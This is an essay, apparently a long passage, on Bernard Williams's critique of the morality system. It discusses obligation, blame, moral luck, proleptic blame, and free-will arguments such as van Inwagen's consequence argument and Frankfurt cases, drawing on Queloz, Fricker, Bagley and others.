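The explanation begins with obligation, which in everyday life is one consideration among others. Williams does not object to obligation in this sense, but the morality system relies on a special kind, which he calls moral obligation. This is what a person concludes she ought to do after weighing everything up, so it must be something she can do. If she concludes that she ought to do something impossible, she has to think again.

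It follows that moral obligations can't conflict. Suppose you have promised to be in Leeds at noon and in London at noon. If you are obliged to do each, you seem to be obliged to do both. But you can't do both, and nobody is obliged to do what she can't, so one of the obligations was only apparent. Once you have kept the more important promise, you have nothing to reproach yourself with. Williams finds this hard to believe. He points out that if real obligations could never conflict, you could not get into such a conflict even through your own fault, and he asks what you have got into when you make two promises you can't both keep.

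Moral obligation is also inescapable. A man who says he doesn't care about morality is still bound by it, and others may blame him when he ignores it. Williams compares morality to the law of a republic that "allows no emigration". Blame is the characteristic reaction within this system, and people turn it on themselves as guilt or remorse. Someone who never felt either would not count as a full moral agent.

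People are blamed for breaking obligations, so they look for something that will cancel the blame. Suppose you have promised to visit a friend, and at the last minute you get a unique chance to help an important cause at the same hour. You might reasonably take it. But within the morality system, as Williams puts it, only an obligation can beat an obligation, so your only sure defence is that you were under a more stringent one.

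To explain where the second obligation came from, you would have to say that people are obliged to help important causes when the occasion is unusually favourable, since they are not obliged to do everything they can for every good cause. Williams calls this explanation a limp suggestion. General obligations like this are also hard to get rid of. On any free afternoon there will be some good cause you could be helping, and you may end up needing a duty to yourself, which he calls a fraudulent item, just to do what you wanted to do.

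Gilbert Harman pointed out to Williams that even a severe moralist would let you break a minor promise to protect a vital interest of your own, without claiming that you were obliged to break it. Williams accepts this, but suspects the moralist of thinking that the friend you made the promise to is then obliged to release you, so that an obligation still overrides your promise. This explanation is ingenious but strained, and it is easier to believe that moralists allow a few exceptions to the rule that only an obligation can override another.

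In Williams's own account, obligations let people rely on one another by giving certain considerations a high priority when people decide what to do. Not killing is important in itself, but a promise can give the same sort of priority to something trivial, like being at a particular café at four. Williams calls this "portable reliability". He thinks it is "cleaner just to say" that an important enough cause can outweigh a promise without being an obligation too.

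The morality system relies heavily on blame. People within it blame anyone who breaks an obligation, including those who never accepted the system, and they treat blame as more serious than dislike or disappointment. It therefore matters very much that they blame only those who deserve it. Williams says the moral law is "unequivocally just in its ideas of responsibility", by which he means that it allows blame only for what people do voluntarily. The difficulty is in deciding how voluntary an act must be for the blame to be completely just.

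### One punch and its history

Suppose Daniel punches a stranger outside a pub and breaks his jaw. Before blaming him, you would want to know whether he threw the punch or someone knocked his arm, whether he knew what he was doing, and whether he meant to hurt the man. Williams thinks that in everyday life, asking whether someone acted voluntarily means asking roughly these questions. Daniel threw the punch knowingly and meant to hurt the man, and most people would blame him without asking whether he was free to have a different character.

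Now suppose Daniel's sister tells you more about him. Their father hit him most weeks, and by nine he had learned that boys who hit first get hurt less. His temper now flares up before he has time to think. Another man outside the pub had drunk as much and heard the same insult, but he grew up in a gentle home and felt no urge to hit anyone. If you blame Daniel and think well of the other man, you seem to be judging them partly by their fathers. You might then ask whether Daniel chose to be the sort of person who would mean to hit someone.

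Perhaps he did, in part. When he was nineteen, a probation officer found him a place on a course for people with violent tempers, and he walked out after two sessions. His older brother finished the same course and has not hit anyone since. It seems fair to blame Daniel for walking out, but he did so because he distrusted officials and couldn't sit still, traits he had not chosen. His brother was more patient, thanks partly to a teacher who had taken an interest in him. You could look for an earlier choice that made Daniel distrustful, but he would already have had a character when he made it.

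You go further back each time because it seems unfair to blame Daniel for his bad luck, so you set the luck aside and look for what he contributed himself. Williams thinks that morality leads people in this way to demand total voluntariness, which would "cut through character and psychological or social determination". Blame could then rest on "the agent's own contribution, no more and no less".

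Morality seems to need a self without any character, but the search for one can't succeed. A person without a temper, habits, attachments or any other trait would have no reason to finish a course rather than leave it. Queloz (2022) argues in *A Shelter from Luck* that such a self could not choose its own circumstances or character, because it would have no commitments from which to see the value of anything.

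Many people would stop much earlier, after blaming Daniel a little less because of his childhood. This is sensible, and nothing in Williams's argument counts against it. But if they blame him less *because* he didn't choose his childhood, they will find it hard to say why the same reason doesn't apply to his impatience at nineteen. They can say that they have to draw the line somewhere, or that he still had enough control to be worth blaming, but neither answer claims that the blame is perfectly fair.

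Williams thinks everyday blame can stop early because it is only one of the ways people influence each other. Parents, teachers and friends also shape people's desires and characters by encouraging and discouraging them, accepting and rejecting them. The teacher who took an interest in Daniel's brother did more to prevent violence than anyone who blamed Daniel afterwards. People within the morality system overlook these other influences and consider only the judgement of a single act. If that judgement has to do justice to a whole life, it is unsurprising that they ask for a will independent of that life.

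### The hope of ultimate justice

Williams finds this demand for freedom understandable. He thinks most good things in life, including the qualities people admire, are not distributed justly, though the distribution may not be unjust either. Some people are clever, charming and loved, others are not, and few of them did much to bring this about. Morality seems to offer one kind of value that doesn't depend on luck. Daniel may never be rich or popular, but on this view he can be as good as anyone, because all he has to do is try.

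For moral value to make up for everything else, it has to be what ultimately matters. Williams says it would be no good as a "consolation prize" for people who are not happy, talented or loved. It has to depend on trying rather than success, since success depends partly on luck. Because some people are better at trying than others, it must depend on a kind of trying for which everyone is equally well equipped. This is the ideal that human existence can be ultimately just. Williams thinks Kant gave it its most unqualified form and one of its most moving.

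Kant's version is democratic in that everyone who can reason can be fully moral. Thomas notes that the ancient Stoics had also tried to make the best kind of life independent of luck, but they accepted that being capable of such a life took some luck. Kant removed that luck as well. Thomas compares the result to Pelagianism, the doctrine that people can earn salvation by their own efforts, which the Church condemned as heresy in the fifth century.

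Orthodox Christianity offered no such guarantee, since God's grace did not depend on merit. Williams also argues that anyone who believed in heaven and hell would care which one he was going to, whatever he thought of morality, whereas pure moral value is supremely important only to someone who already takes the moral point of view. If Daniel has lost his job and his girlfriend, he may not be much comforted to hear that he was as free as anyone to have a good will.

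Williams calls the idea of a value beyond all luck an illusion, because the capacity to try is partly a matter of luck. Kant avoided this conclusion by holding that the rational self is free from causality. Unless that or something like it is true, Daniel's history has affected every part of him. Williams argues for this only briefly and says almost everyone knows that nobody can meet the demand for total voluntariness.

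Even libertarians don't clearly disagree. Kane's businesswoman is torn between conscience and ambition, and may settle which of them prevails, but she did not create either from nothing. Her upbringing greatly influences how strong each one is. If her choice is undetermined, some of what she becomes may not depend on her past, but that falls far short of a contribution that owes nothing to luck. A convinced Kantian could still insist on a self outside the causal order. Given what most other people believe, including most believers in free will, Williams is right that the demand is excessive.

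Williams credits the ideal with helping to produce some actual justice in the world, and with mobilising power and opportunities to compensate people for bad luck. But he worries that when people lose faith in it, they may conclude that without total voluntariness there is only force, and that without ultimately pure justice there is no justice. The second conclusion, he says, "always has its greedy friends". Someone who doesn't want to pay for Daniel's course, for example, would be glad to hear that justice is an illusion.

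### A shelter from luck

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts Williams's description of the morality system into nine theses, on topics including the impossibility of conflict, the inescapability of obligation, blame and voluntariness. Queloz warns that any description of the system risks becoming a list of things Williams happened to dislike. Queloz finds the connection between the theses in a postscript to the paper "Moral Luck", where Williams says that the point of this conception of morality is partly "to provide a shelter against luck".

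On this reading, the system is made of four elements that are useful even to people who have no thought of escaping from luck. Any society needs at least a rough distinction between people who consider others and people who consider only themselves, some idea of obligation, some distinction between the voluntary and the involuntary, and some practice of blame. Queloz uses an example from Williams's first book of a businessman who gives money for famine relief to improve his reputation. The gift does some good, but people have a reason to save their special approval for donors who care about the hungry, since those donors are more likely to give again when it won't help their reputation.

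Queloz then asks how to turn these materials into a shelter from luck. Moral value must first become supreme, so that bad luck in other parts of life hardly counts. Moral demands must also apply to everyone, everywhere. Obligation suits this purpose because people developed it to meet urgent, basic needs and always meant it to take priority over other considerations.

The shelter would still be unfair if some people found it easier to enter than others. Queloz calls this the "unequal access problem", and it explains why the system requires so much freedom. If moral worth depended on results, a clumsy rescuer would have less of it than a skilful one, so it has to depend on motives. But upbringing affects motives, as it did Daniel's, so the right motive must be one that everybody has simply by being rational. Temperament also affects how easily people act on that motive. Moral worth must therefore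 depend on a will that isn't shaped by anything particular to the person, and blame must depend on that will alone, so that Daniel and his brother start as equals.

Queloz (2024), in *Moralism as a Dualism in Ethics and Politics*, describes another way that morality comes to demand a will free of luck. Praise can make people more conscientious, but it can't do much to make them brilliant at mathematics, so we naturally think of conscientiousness as a moral quality and of mathematical brilliance as a gift. As long as the will depends partly on luck, however, this is only a difference of degree. To make it sharp, a moralist has to say that conscientiousness depends entirely on the will, and that the will depends on nothing else. Queloz finds two desires behind the system, a longing for life to be ultimately just and a wish to control whether one's own life goes well.

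The reconstruction explains why a system organised around obligation cares so much about free will, and why its defenders deny that obligations conflict. If obligations could conflict, bad luck might force a decent person to choose between two wrongs, and she would be to blame whatever she did.

This explanation is less certain as history. Queloz admits that it is hard to tell whether Williams attributed the longing for ultimate justice to particular societies or to human beings in general. He suggests that the concern with fairness is old and perhaps innate, but that people could not believe in *ultimate* fairness until Plato had separated the soul from the body. That is plausible, but establishing it would take much more evidence.

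The demand for a pure will may also have less attractive sources. Queloz mentions several that Williams discusses, including a resentment that Nietzsche described. The man with the broken jaw may want to believe that Daniel could simply have stopped himself, whatever his past, because he could then blame Daniel without reservation. Fair-minded people ask for a pure will for a different reason, to protect offenders from undeserved blame. Queloz can accept both motives, since he says that several support the idea, but the resentful one suggests that the longing for justice does not explain the whole demand.

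Queloz uses the reconstruction to make two criticisms. The first is that if people blamed others only for acts that were voluntary in this total sense, they would never find anyone to blame, and blame could not do any of the useful things it does now. The second is aimed at people who no longer believe in a pure will but still think blame would require one, and who conclude that nobody is ever to blame. Queloz thinks they have given up the belief but kept the standard that went with it, and he compares them to atheists who believe that everything is permitted because God does not exist.

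A sceptic about responsibility will reply that explaining where a standard came from does not show that it is wrong. This is a good reply, and Queloz does not claim that the sceptic has any facts wrong. He says the sceptic's attitude is bad in a way that is "ethical rather than cognitive", because it doesn't help us to live. His argument therefore depends on whether people can reasonably do without the standard, which the reconstruction alone can't settle.

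### Does anyone actually hold this morality?

Several philosophers have objected that Williams attacks a morality that hardly anyone accepts. Watanabe's *Morality as Misconception of Life* collects their arguments. In 1987, Stephen Darwall said that ordinary moral theories do not require more than one can reasonably expect of human beings. He thought Williams had confused a person's final obligation, which she can't escape, with provisional ones that other considerations may override. Robert Louden added in 2007 that even Kant is less strict than Williams makes him out to be, since he recognises "imperfect" duties, such as the duty to help others, which people have some choice about how to fulfil.

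Two other critics doubted that Williams had described ordinary people. In 2015 Maudemarie Clark argued that people can be committed to morality without feeling that its obligations are inescapable, and that the dispute might be largely about how to use the word "moral". In 2022 Brian Leiter called the idea that real people feel overwhelmed by obligation "a pure philosopher's fantasy".

These critics have a strong case about obligation. Most people who spend a Sunday gardening don't think they need a duty to themselves to justify it.

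Watanabe accepts this for the sake of argument and replies that strict obligation was never the main target. Williams writes that morality "encourages" the idea that only an obligation can beat an obligation, and he speaks of pressures within the system, which suggests that strict obligation is something the system tends to produce. The underlying commitment is to voluntariness, the conviction that people are to blame only for what is truly up to them. Watanabe supports this with an earlier paper in which Williams says that moral obligations just are those "oughts" to which people attach blame and similar reactions. If so, blame is more basic than strict obligation, and the obligation that critics have been arguing about is one of its by-products.

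This is a convincing reading of Williams, and it answers Louden in particular. Kant may allow people some choice about when to help others, but he also places free will outside causation, which is what Williams objects to.

Watanabe is less convincing on how widespread the commitment is. Watanabe says that few moral theories have challenged the principle that people are to blame only if they could have acted otherwise, but many compatibilists reject it. Others accept it but take "could have acted otherwise" to mean that Daniel would have held back if he had wanted to, which doesn't require him to have chosen his temper. So the principle's popularity doesn't show that people want total voluntariness. Watanabe also says that people outside philosophy have a strong intuition that only acts of free will deserve blame, but cites no surveys.

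Some experiments are relevant, although nobody designed them to test Williams. In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described two imaginary universes to students at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including human decisions. Universe B is the same except that earlier events do not completely cause human decisions. More than 90 per cent of the students thought Universe B was more like ours. When the researchers asked one group whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, 86 per cent said no. Another group read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and kills his wife and three children to be with his secretary. In that group, 72 per cent said Bill was fully morally responsible.

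In 2010 Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues reported that most of the students they questioned in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia thought moral responsibility was incompatible with determinism. In 2019 Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues published a survey of 5,268 people in twenty countries. Participants generally held a wrongdoer responsible even if he had no alternative, or was not the ultimate source of what he did. Americans, Europeans and people in the Middle East tended to blame him more if he was the ultimate source, but this mattered much less to participants in Asia.

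These surveys were mainly about determinism, but total voluntariness requires more than the absence of determinism. A man in Universe B might still act from a temper he never chose. With that caveat, the results fit Williams's remark that the morality system is "incoherently" part of most people's outlook. Many people set a very high standard for responsibility in general, then relax it when they read about a murderer. The results therefore give some support, at least for modern Western societies, to Watanabe's claim that the commitment to voluntariness is widespread, but the commitment seems to have much less influence on whom people actually blame.

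One of the Utah results is awkward for Williams's claim that almost everyone knows that nobody can meet morality's demand. Nearly all of the Utah students thought that human decisions are an exception to the causes that govern everything else, and people who believe that may well think that the will is as free as morality requires.

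## What does blame do, and what does it require?

People blame one another every day without first deciding how human choices fit into nature, so perhaps blame needs less freedom than the morality system demands. In the fourth section of the Kansas lecture, Williams looks at what people are doing when they blame someone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) counts various reactions as blame, including beliefs, emotions, changed expectations and sanctions. Williams is mainly concerned with what he calls focussed blame, which picks out a particular act or omission and implies that the person should have done something else.

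### Effective blame and justified blame

Compatibilists have usually defended blame by pointing to its good effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* gives the utilitarian version, in which knowing that others will blame us for greed or cruelty gives us a strong motive to avoid both. We gain nothing by blaming someone who acted under another person's threats, and more by blaming whoever made them. The account therefore picks out roughly the right people to blame without appealing to a metaphysically free will. *Praise and Blame* objects that the account leaves out whether people deserve blame. On the utilitarian view, we should flatter a colleague who reacts badly to criticism, and finding fault with him is much like pointing out that a mug is cracked.

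Williams has a different objection, which an example from Miranda Fricker's *What's the Point of Blame?* (2016) can illustrate. You come home from a weekend away to find that your neighbours, who had promised to look after your dog, never walked him. You tell them what you think of them. If they agree with you, they may feel ashamed and do better next time. But if they spent the weekend in hospital with a sick child, they will probably just resent you. Blame often works only on people who think it justified. But "justified" cannot mean "effective", because when the resentful neighbours think your blame unjustified, they are thinking that they did nothing wrong, not that blame won't work on them.

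The purpose of blame may still be to change people's behaviour, but if it is, that can't be obvious to the people on whom blame works. Williams thinks that justifying blame by its effects best suits a society in which the people who understand the justification are not the ones whose behaviour needs changing. Elsewhere he called a similar outlook "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors. Such an outlook conflicts with an ideal he calls social transparency, which is that a community's ethical institutions should not depend on its members misunderstanding how they work.

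Williams says that the usual compatibilist account underrates blame by treating it as a mere instrument, when blame works largely because people don't see it as one. He also says that the account gives blame too much importance. Compatibilists, like libertarians, assume that blame is "the real thing" in ethics, so when they give up the libertarian's kind of freedom, they feel obliged to find another purpose for blame.

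Williams detects "a rather shifty thought" behind the search for a justification of blame. Compatibilists seem to think that blame would need no further justification if people had the kind of freedom libertarians describe, and that since people don't, something else must justify it. But if blame needs a justification because it is unpleasant, it would need one just as much if libertarians were right.

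Blame also relies on the other ways people influence each other. Children learn what blame is when adults blame them, often before they are old enough to deserve it by the standards applied to them later. A three-year-old whose father scolds her for pulling the cat's tail learns from it partly because she loves him and wants his approval, and without those feelings the scolding would mean nothing to her.

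### Reasons a person can reach

When you tell your neighbours that they ought to have walked the dog, you imply that there was a reason for *them* to walk him, not just that you had a reason to want them to. Williams's general view of what it is to have a reason leads him to think this implication is often false. He sets out that view in *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* (Williams 1995), which he wrote in 1989.

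Williams thinks a person has a reason to do something only if he could conclude that he should do it by deliberating soundly from the motives he already has. These motives include his values, loyalties and projects as well as his desires. Williams calls these reasons internal. An external reason would apply to someone whatever his motives were, and Williams denies that there are any.

A person can be wrong about his internal reasons. In an example from an earlier paper, a man wants gin and believes his glass contains it, but the glass contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to drink what is in the glass, but he doesn't, since he wants to drink it only because he mistakes it for gin. A person can also have reasons he hasn't noticed. Williams counts imagination as part of deliberation, so someone may discover a reason to stay in his job by vividly picturing what leaving would do to his family.

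The 1989 paper describes a man who treats his wife badly. Someone tells him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, namely that she is his wife. He replies that he doesn't care. Suppose this is true, and that neither new facts nor imagination would lead him from anything he does care about to treating her better. Williams would still call him ungrateful, selfish and brutal, and say that it would be better if he changed. The only thing he refuses to add is that the man has a reason to change. A believer in external reasons insists on adding this, but Williams can't see what it adds to the other criticisms of the man.

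Many philosophers disagree. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, says that Williams's argument looks perplexingly weak on the usual interpretations, though he thinks that everyone has misinterpreted it. But Bagley (2017), in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, points out that people who believe in external reasons also face the difficulty about blame. Even if the husband has such a reason, nothing in him responds to it, so it is still puzzling what anyone hopes to achieve by reproaching him.

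### The fiction in blame, and how it can come true

Williams says that blame rests partly on a fiction, the idea that ethical reasons must always have been available to the person at fault. Often they were, and blame then involves no fiction. The friend who stayed in bed remembered her promise and presumably cared about you, so she had a reason to get up. In other cases the person had no such reason, or too weak a one, but people who blame him speak as if he had a sufficient reason.

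Williams thinks the fiction is useful. By treating people as if they already shared our ethical reasons, we try to recruit them into a community that does share them, or to keep them there. He places blame "between coercion and full deliberative co-operation", since someone who blames you is neither simply forcing you to behave nor simply reasoning with you from things you both accept.

In the 1989 paper he explains how the recruiting works and calls the mechanism proleptic. Prolepsis is a figure of speech that describes something as already being what it will become, as when a gangster tells a living man that he is dead. Someone who blames proleptically treats the other person as already having a reason, which may help to give him one. The mechanism relies on a motive that most people have, "a desire to be respected by people whom, in turn, one respects".

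Suppose your neighbour Tom promises to walk your dog while you are away for the weekend, but leaves it indoors with a full bowl. He thinks a dog is fine like that for two days, and regards his promise as a formality. He likes you, though, and thinks you have good judgement. You ask him how he could leave the dog like that when he had said he was happy to help. You speak as if he already saw what was wrong with it. At first he minds only that you think badly of him, but this gives him a reason to keep his word next time, because he wants to be someone you respect. Then he wonders why you are so upset. He pictures the dog waiting at the door all weekend, and begins to see his behaviour as you see it. The next time you go away, he walks the dog for its own sake, and would do so even if you never found out.

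Bagley's main example, from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*, ends worse. Margaret's sister Helen has had an affair and is about to leave England. Margaret asks her husband, Henry Wilcox, to let the sisters spend Helen's last night at his first wife's cottage. Henry refuses, though he was unfaithful to his first wife and Margaret has forgiven him for it. She seizes his hands and demands that he see the connection. He stammers that the cases are different, then accuses her of blackmail and says he always ignores threats. Margaret lets go of his hands. When she next sees him, she is no longer angry and tells him she is leaving him.

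Margaret treats Henry as a man who could recognise his own offence in Helen's. But he takes her reproach as pressure, and his policy is not to give in to pressure, so he never asks whether she is right. The desire to be respected gives her no way to influence him, at least that afternoon, and she can only go on being angry or give up.

Her speech also shows a weakness in Williams's mechanism. She tells Henry not to repent, because men like him use repentance to avoid seeing what they have done. She would gain nothing if he gave way only to win back her good opinion. Bagley develops this objection, which he takes from Pamela Hieronymi. A pupil may wear the school colours on match day because he wants the star quarterback to respect him, without seeing any other point in it. Similarly, if Tom had said only "I wouldn't have done it if I'd known you would mind so much", you might have felt insulted,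 because he would have been treating your feelings as the problem rather than how the dog spent the weekend.

This criticism is fair if the desire for respect is all that moves the offender. But in Tom's case, that desire first made him take your complaint seriously enough to think about the dog, and what he then saw gave him a different reason. Fricker describes the mechanism in much the same way. Because the offender wants to be someone the blamer respects, the blame affects him enough at first that he feels a little sorry or starts to question what he did, and this brings him closer to recognising the reason he had ignored.

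But Tom's case raises another difficulty. If imagination alone could have led him from his existing motives to walking the dog, then on Williams's own definition he had a reason to walk it all along. You could simply have told him how dogs behave when left alone. Bagley turns this into a dilemma. If clear thinking would have led the offender to the right conclusion, information seems more useful than anger. If not, he is like the brutal husband, and addressing him at all seems futile.

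Bagley avoids the dilemma with an idea he finds in Williams, that there may be no fact about which conclusion a person would reach. Sound deliberation might lead Henry to see that he has done what Helen did, but it might equally lead him to decide that a man's affairs are different. Margaret is entitled to speak to him because he could reach the first conclusion. Her anger makes sense too, because he could reach the second, and she is ready to oppose him if he does. This explains better than Williams does why people feel so strongly when they blame someone whose response is still in doubt. It also makes blame less of a fiction, since Margaret need not pretend that Henry already has a decisive reason. She is demanding that he think about his conduct in a way he is able to.

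### What blame is for

Fricker takes exchanges like yours with Tom to be the basic kind of blame, which she calls Communicative Blame. The wronged person lets the wrongdoer know, with feeling, that he is at fault. The aim is to make him feel remorse, by which Fricker means a painful understanding of the wrong he has done. If the blame succeeds, they come to understand what happened more similarly and to act on more of the same reasons.

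The person who starts the exchange may also be the one who changes. If you tell a close friend that her remark about you was disloyal, she may answer that she is entitled to her own opinions and convince you that you were making a fuss about nothing.

Fricker tries to derive other kinds of blame from this one. Two friends listening to the news might disagree about whether employers or union leaders are to blame for a strike by French lorry drivers. Neither is upset or expects to make anyone in France feel remorse. But each wants the other to see the dispute as he does, and Fricker regards this as a remnant of blame's original purpose. She treats silent blame as a message someone has decided not to send. This is plausible when someone keeps quiet to avoid a row, but less so when someone blames a long-dead tyrant, because they never had a message to send.

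Fricker recognises that whether blame improves people is partly an empirical question. She cites a 2006 study by Alexander Czopp and colleagues as evidence that confronting people can make them feel bad and correct their behaviour, even on a subject as fraught as racism. If blame turned out usually to make some kinds of offender more stubborn, she would recommend a gentler approach with them, such as simply describing how their behaviour affected you.

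She worries more about cases in which blame works. A fundamentalist father thinks that girls should not be educated, and blames his daughter for wanting to go to school. The daughter respects him and wants his respect. The same mechanism that led Tom to care about a dog may lead her to give up her education. Williams's account doesn't rule this out, because the desire to be respected by people one respects is only as good a guide as those people are.

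McGeer (2019), in *Scaffolding agency*, gives blame an even larger part in shaping people. She argues that the "reactive attitudes", P. F. Strawson's name for responses such as resentment, indignation and gratitude, help to develop and maintain the capacities that make someone a responsible agent. The friend who finds it hard to get up to keep a promise may become better at it partly because people are annoyed when she doesn't. *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* (2023) quotes McGeer as requiring only that a responsible person have a "susceptibility to the scaffolding power of the reactive attitudes".

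McGeer thinks this explains why people who meet the requirement genuinely deserve to be treated as responsible. It does explain why it may be reasonable to expect more of your friend than she has managed so far. It is less clear that she deserves blame for *this* morning, if she needed self-control that your blame would help her acquire. McGeer can answer that your friend was already open to this kind of influence, and that responsibility consists in being open to it. On that view, though, a person whom no blame could influence would not be responsible for anything, however terrible his acts.

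### Robert Harris

Robert Harris murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978, and the state executed him in 1992. The philosopher Gary Watson made him a standard example in discussions of responsibility. Watson argued that Harris had the moral understanding a small child might lack, but that his heart was "frozen".

Williams says that some people have no general disposition to care how others react to them, so the proleptic mechanism can't work on them. In such cases, he writes, "we cease to blame", and regard the person as hopeless and dangerous. Russell objects that Harris seems to be exactly such a person, yet also seems a clear example of someone who deserves blame. Watson had noticed that if Harris's callousness excused him, it would excuse everyone who was evil in the same way.

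Russell's own view comes from Hume, for whom blame is a response to a person's bad qualities, whether or not it could improve him. Russell thinks that Williams has made blame too much like punishment, which people impose deliberately and can suspend if it serves no purpose. We may blame someone whether we want to or not. We can blame people without telling them, and we can blame the dead. Russell favours an amended Humean view, on which a person is open to blame if he can understand our moral reactions and our reasons for them, even if he could never come to share those reasons.

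Williams can say that blaming Harris is unjustified because it implies something false. If telling Harris that he ought to have spared the boys implies that he had a reason to spare them, and he had none, then the implication is false, and in his case nothing anyone says will make it true. It would be odd for Williams to say instead that the blame is unjustified because it wouldn't work, since he has argued that "justified" doesn't mean "effective".

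This reply is consistent, but it does not fit how people blame. Few people who condemn Harris think that he cared about the boys but failed to act on that concern. If they learn that he didn't care at all, they are likely to condemn him more. Strawson observed, in a passage that Bagley quotes, that resentment generally increases with the offender's indifference to the injury. So some of what we call blame doesn't require the thought that the person had a reason to act better.

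Bagley nevertheless defends part of what Williams says. If the mother of one of the boys kept hoping that Harris would understand what he had done, and suffered each time he failed to, she would be giving him a kind of power over her. It might be better for her to stop addressing him. Bagley thinks people's outrage at such a man may really be addressed to one another, and he cites Harris's fellow prisoners, who mostly wanted nothing to do with him. He also counts contempt as a form of blame, and a more severe one than anger, so people can stop trying to reach Harris and still blame him.

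This conclusion seems right, and Williams has to give up very little to accept it. He can still say that the kind of blame Margaret tried on Henry makes no sense with Harris, and he can still call Harris cruel, as he calls the husband brutal. But we might also call a dog that has killed a child "hopeless and dangerous", and Russell is right that Harris, unlike the dog, is still someone who did wrong.

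### Could people know all this and go on blaming?

Williams criticised the utilitarian justification of blame because blame would not work on people who understood that justification. His own account may face the same problem, since blame might stop working if everyone knew that it rests partly on a fiction and recruits people by playing on their desire for respect.

Queloz (2021), in *The Self-Effacing Functionality of Blame*, gives the fullest answer to part of this question. He imagines people who blame one another purely for the sake of the results. You could tell Tom off for neglecting the dog, for example, without caring about dogs, just because life is pleasanter when neighbours are reliable. But Tom could not accept your blame on the grounds that it is useful. Until he changes, your blame has not had the effect that is supposed to justify it. Once it has changed him, he sees that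 he neglected the dog, and he thinks you were right to blame him for that reason rather than because your blame was useful.

Queloz concludes that blame can be useful only if people engage in it for reasons that do not depend on its usefulness, and he calls such a practice self-effacingly functional. He thinks people can know that blame helps to keep a community's values aligned, provided that they treat this as an explanation of why the practice exists and not as what justifies blaming Tom. If they come to believe that only its effects justify blame, they will find it hard to take Tom's neglect of the dog seriously as a reason to blame him, and blame will begin to lose its effect.

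Some philosophers try to avoid this result while still justifying blame by its effects. Manuel Vargas justifies the practice as a whole by its effects, but particular acts of blame by what people deserve. McGeer suggests we should usually think only about what people deserve, and consider the effects only when something has plainly gone wrong. Queloz, following Williams, replies that both ways of thinking have to fit into one person's life. Someone who believes that what people deserve matters only because it is useful to think so will sooner or later notice that she believes this.

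This may overstate the danger. Parents know that scolding a child is part of bringing her up, and they are still genuinely cross when she hits her brother. Queloz can say that such parents treat the usefulness of scolding as an explanation rather than a justification, but that distinction is hard to maintain. He says that understanding the function of blame should strengthen our confidence in it, which is very close to saying that the function gives us a reason to keep it. Still, he is right that Tom can't be thinking of the usefulness of blame when he accepts that you were right.

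Queloz's answer, however, concerns the function of blame, not the fiction. People can learn that a practice is useful without learning that anything they say in it is false. But if Williams is right about internal reasons, people who blame the brutal husband for not treating his wife better imply something false, and it is less obvious that they could go on blaming him if they knew this.

Williams partly anticipates the problem. He says that people can take blame seriously only because, much of the time, it is connected with reasons that the offender had or might have had. So in ordinary cases, like that of the friend who stayed in bed, learning about the fiction gives you no reason to withdraw what you said. It doesn't undermine the proleptic cases in between either. If Tom discovered how your reproach had worked on him, he would not conclude that the dog had been fine after all. A parent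 who tells a selfish child "You don't want to leave your sister out" may know that this isn't yet true, and the child may remember it years later without feeling deceived, because by then she does care about her sister.

The fiction is harder to maintain when nothing could make it true. Someone who understood Williams's account could still tell the husband that he treats his wife brutally, and could help her leave him, but could not honestly tell him that he had a reason to be kinder all along. Under the morality system, people must be able to say this to everyone who breaks an obligation. Williams thinks that blame works coherently only so far as it "attempts less than morality would like it to do", and people who knew how it worked would have to accept that limit.

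## Must a responsible person have been able to act otherwise?

If you tell the friend who stayed in bed that she ought to have come, you imply that she had a reason to come and seem to imply that she could have. You would withdraw the reproach if you learned that she had been unconscious. More generally, according to the principle of alternative possibilities, a person is morally responsible for what she did only if she could have done something else. The principle sounds like common sense, but it implies that nobody is morally responsible for anything if determinism takes away everyone's alternatives.

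### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is the best-known attempt to show that determinism takes away our ability to act otherwise. Sider, in *Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument*, sets it out using the idea of an unalterable truth. A truth is unalterable if nobody has ever been able to do anything that might have made it false. It is unalterable that there were dinosaurs, but presumably not that your kitchen is yellow, since you could have painted it blue.

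The argument relies on two rules. The first is that every necessary truth is unalterable. The second is that if P is an unalterable truth, and it is also unalterable that if P is true then Q is true, then Q is unalterable too.

Let L be a full statement of the laws of nature and P a complete description of the world on some day in the time of the dinosaurs.

1. Suppose determinism is true. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, L and P then entail every later truth, including the truth that your friend stayed in bed. So it is a necessary truth that if L holds, then if P holds, she stays in bed.
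2. Necessary truths are unalterable, so this one is.
3. L is unalterable, because nobody can change the laws of nature.
4. By the rule about "if", it is therefore unalterable that if P holds, she stays in bed.
5. P is unalterable, because nobody can do anything about the distant past.
6. By the same rule, it is unalterable that she stayed in bed. She was never able to do anything that might have got her to your door.

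Older compatibilists thought "she could have come" means only that she would have come if she had wanted to. If they were right, the conclusion is false, and one of the steps must be wrong. Van Inwagen's supporters think this only shows that "could" means more than that. Kane thinks such debates tend to end in stalemate because the two sides interpret words like "can" and "power" differently.

### Frankfurt's controller and Luther's stand

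In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle of alternative possibilities. He imagined that a man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can control Jones's decisions. If Jones seems about to decide against it, Black will make him decide to do it. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

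Many libertarians reject Frankfurt's conclusion, but Kane accepts that the principle is false as a claim about every responsible act. He denies only that Frankfurt-style examples refute it for the self-forming actions through which people shape their own characters. He considers Derk Pereboom's example of Joe, who is thinking of evading his taxes. Joe can't choose to pay unless he first attends to the moral reasons for paying, and if he does, a controller will stop him from acting on them. He ignores them and cheats. Kane says that Joe may well be responsible, but that this choice did not form his character, because he never had a real chance to choose honestly for honest reasons.

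In *Elbow Room*, Daniel Dennett gives an example that involves no controller. Martin Luther is said to have declared, "Here I stand, I can do no other," when he broke with the Church of Rome. Dennett asks us to suppose that this was literally true, and that a man with Luther's character and motives could not have backed down. Luther was still taking full responsibility for what he did, not offering an excuse.

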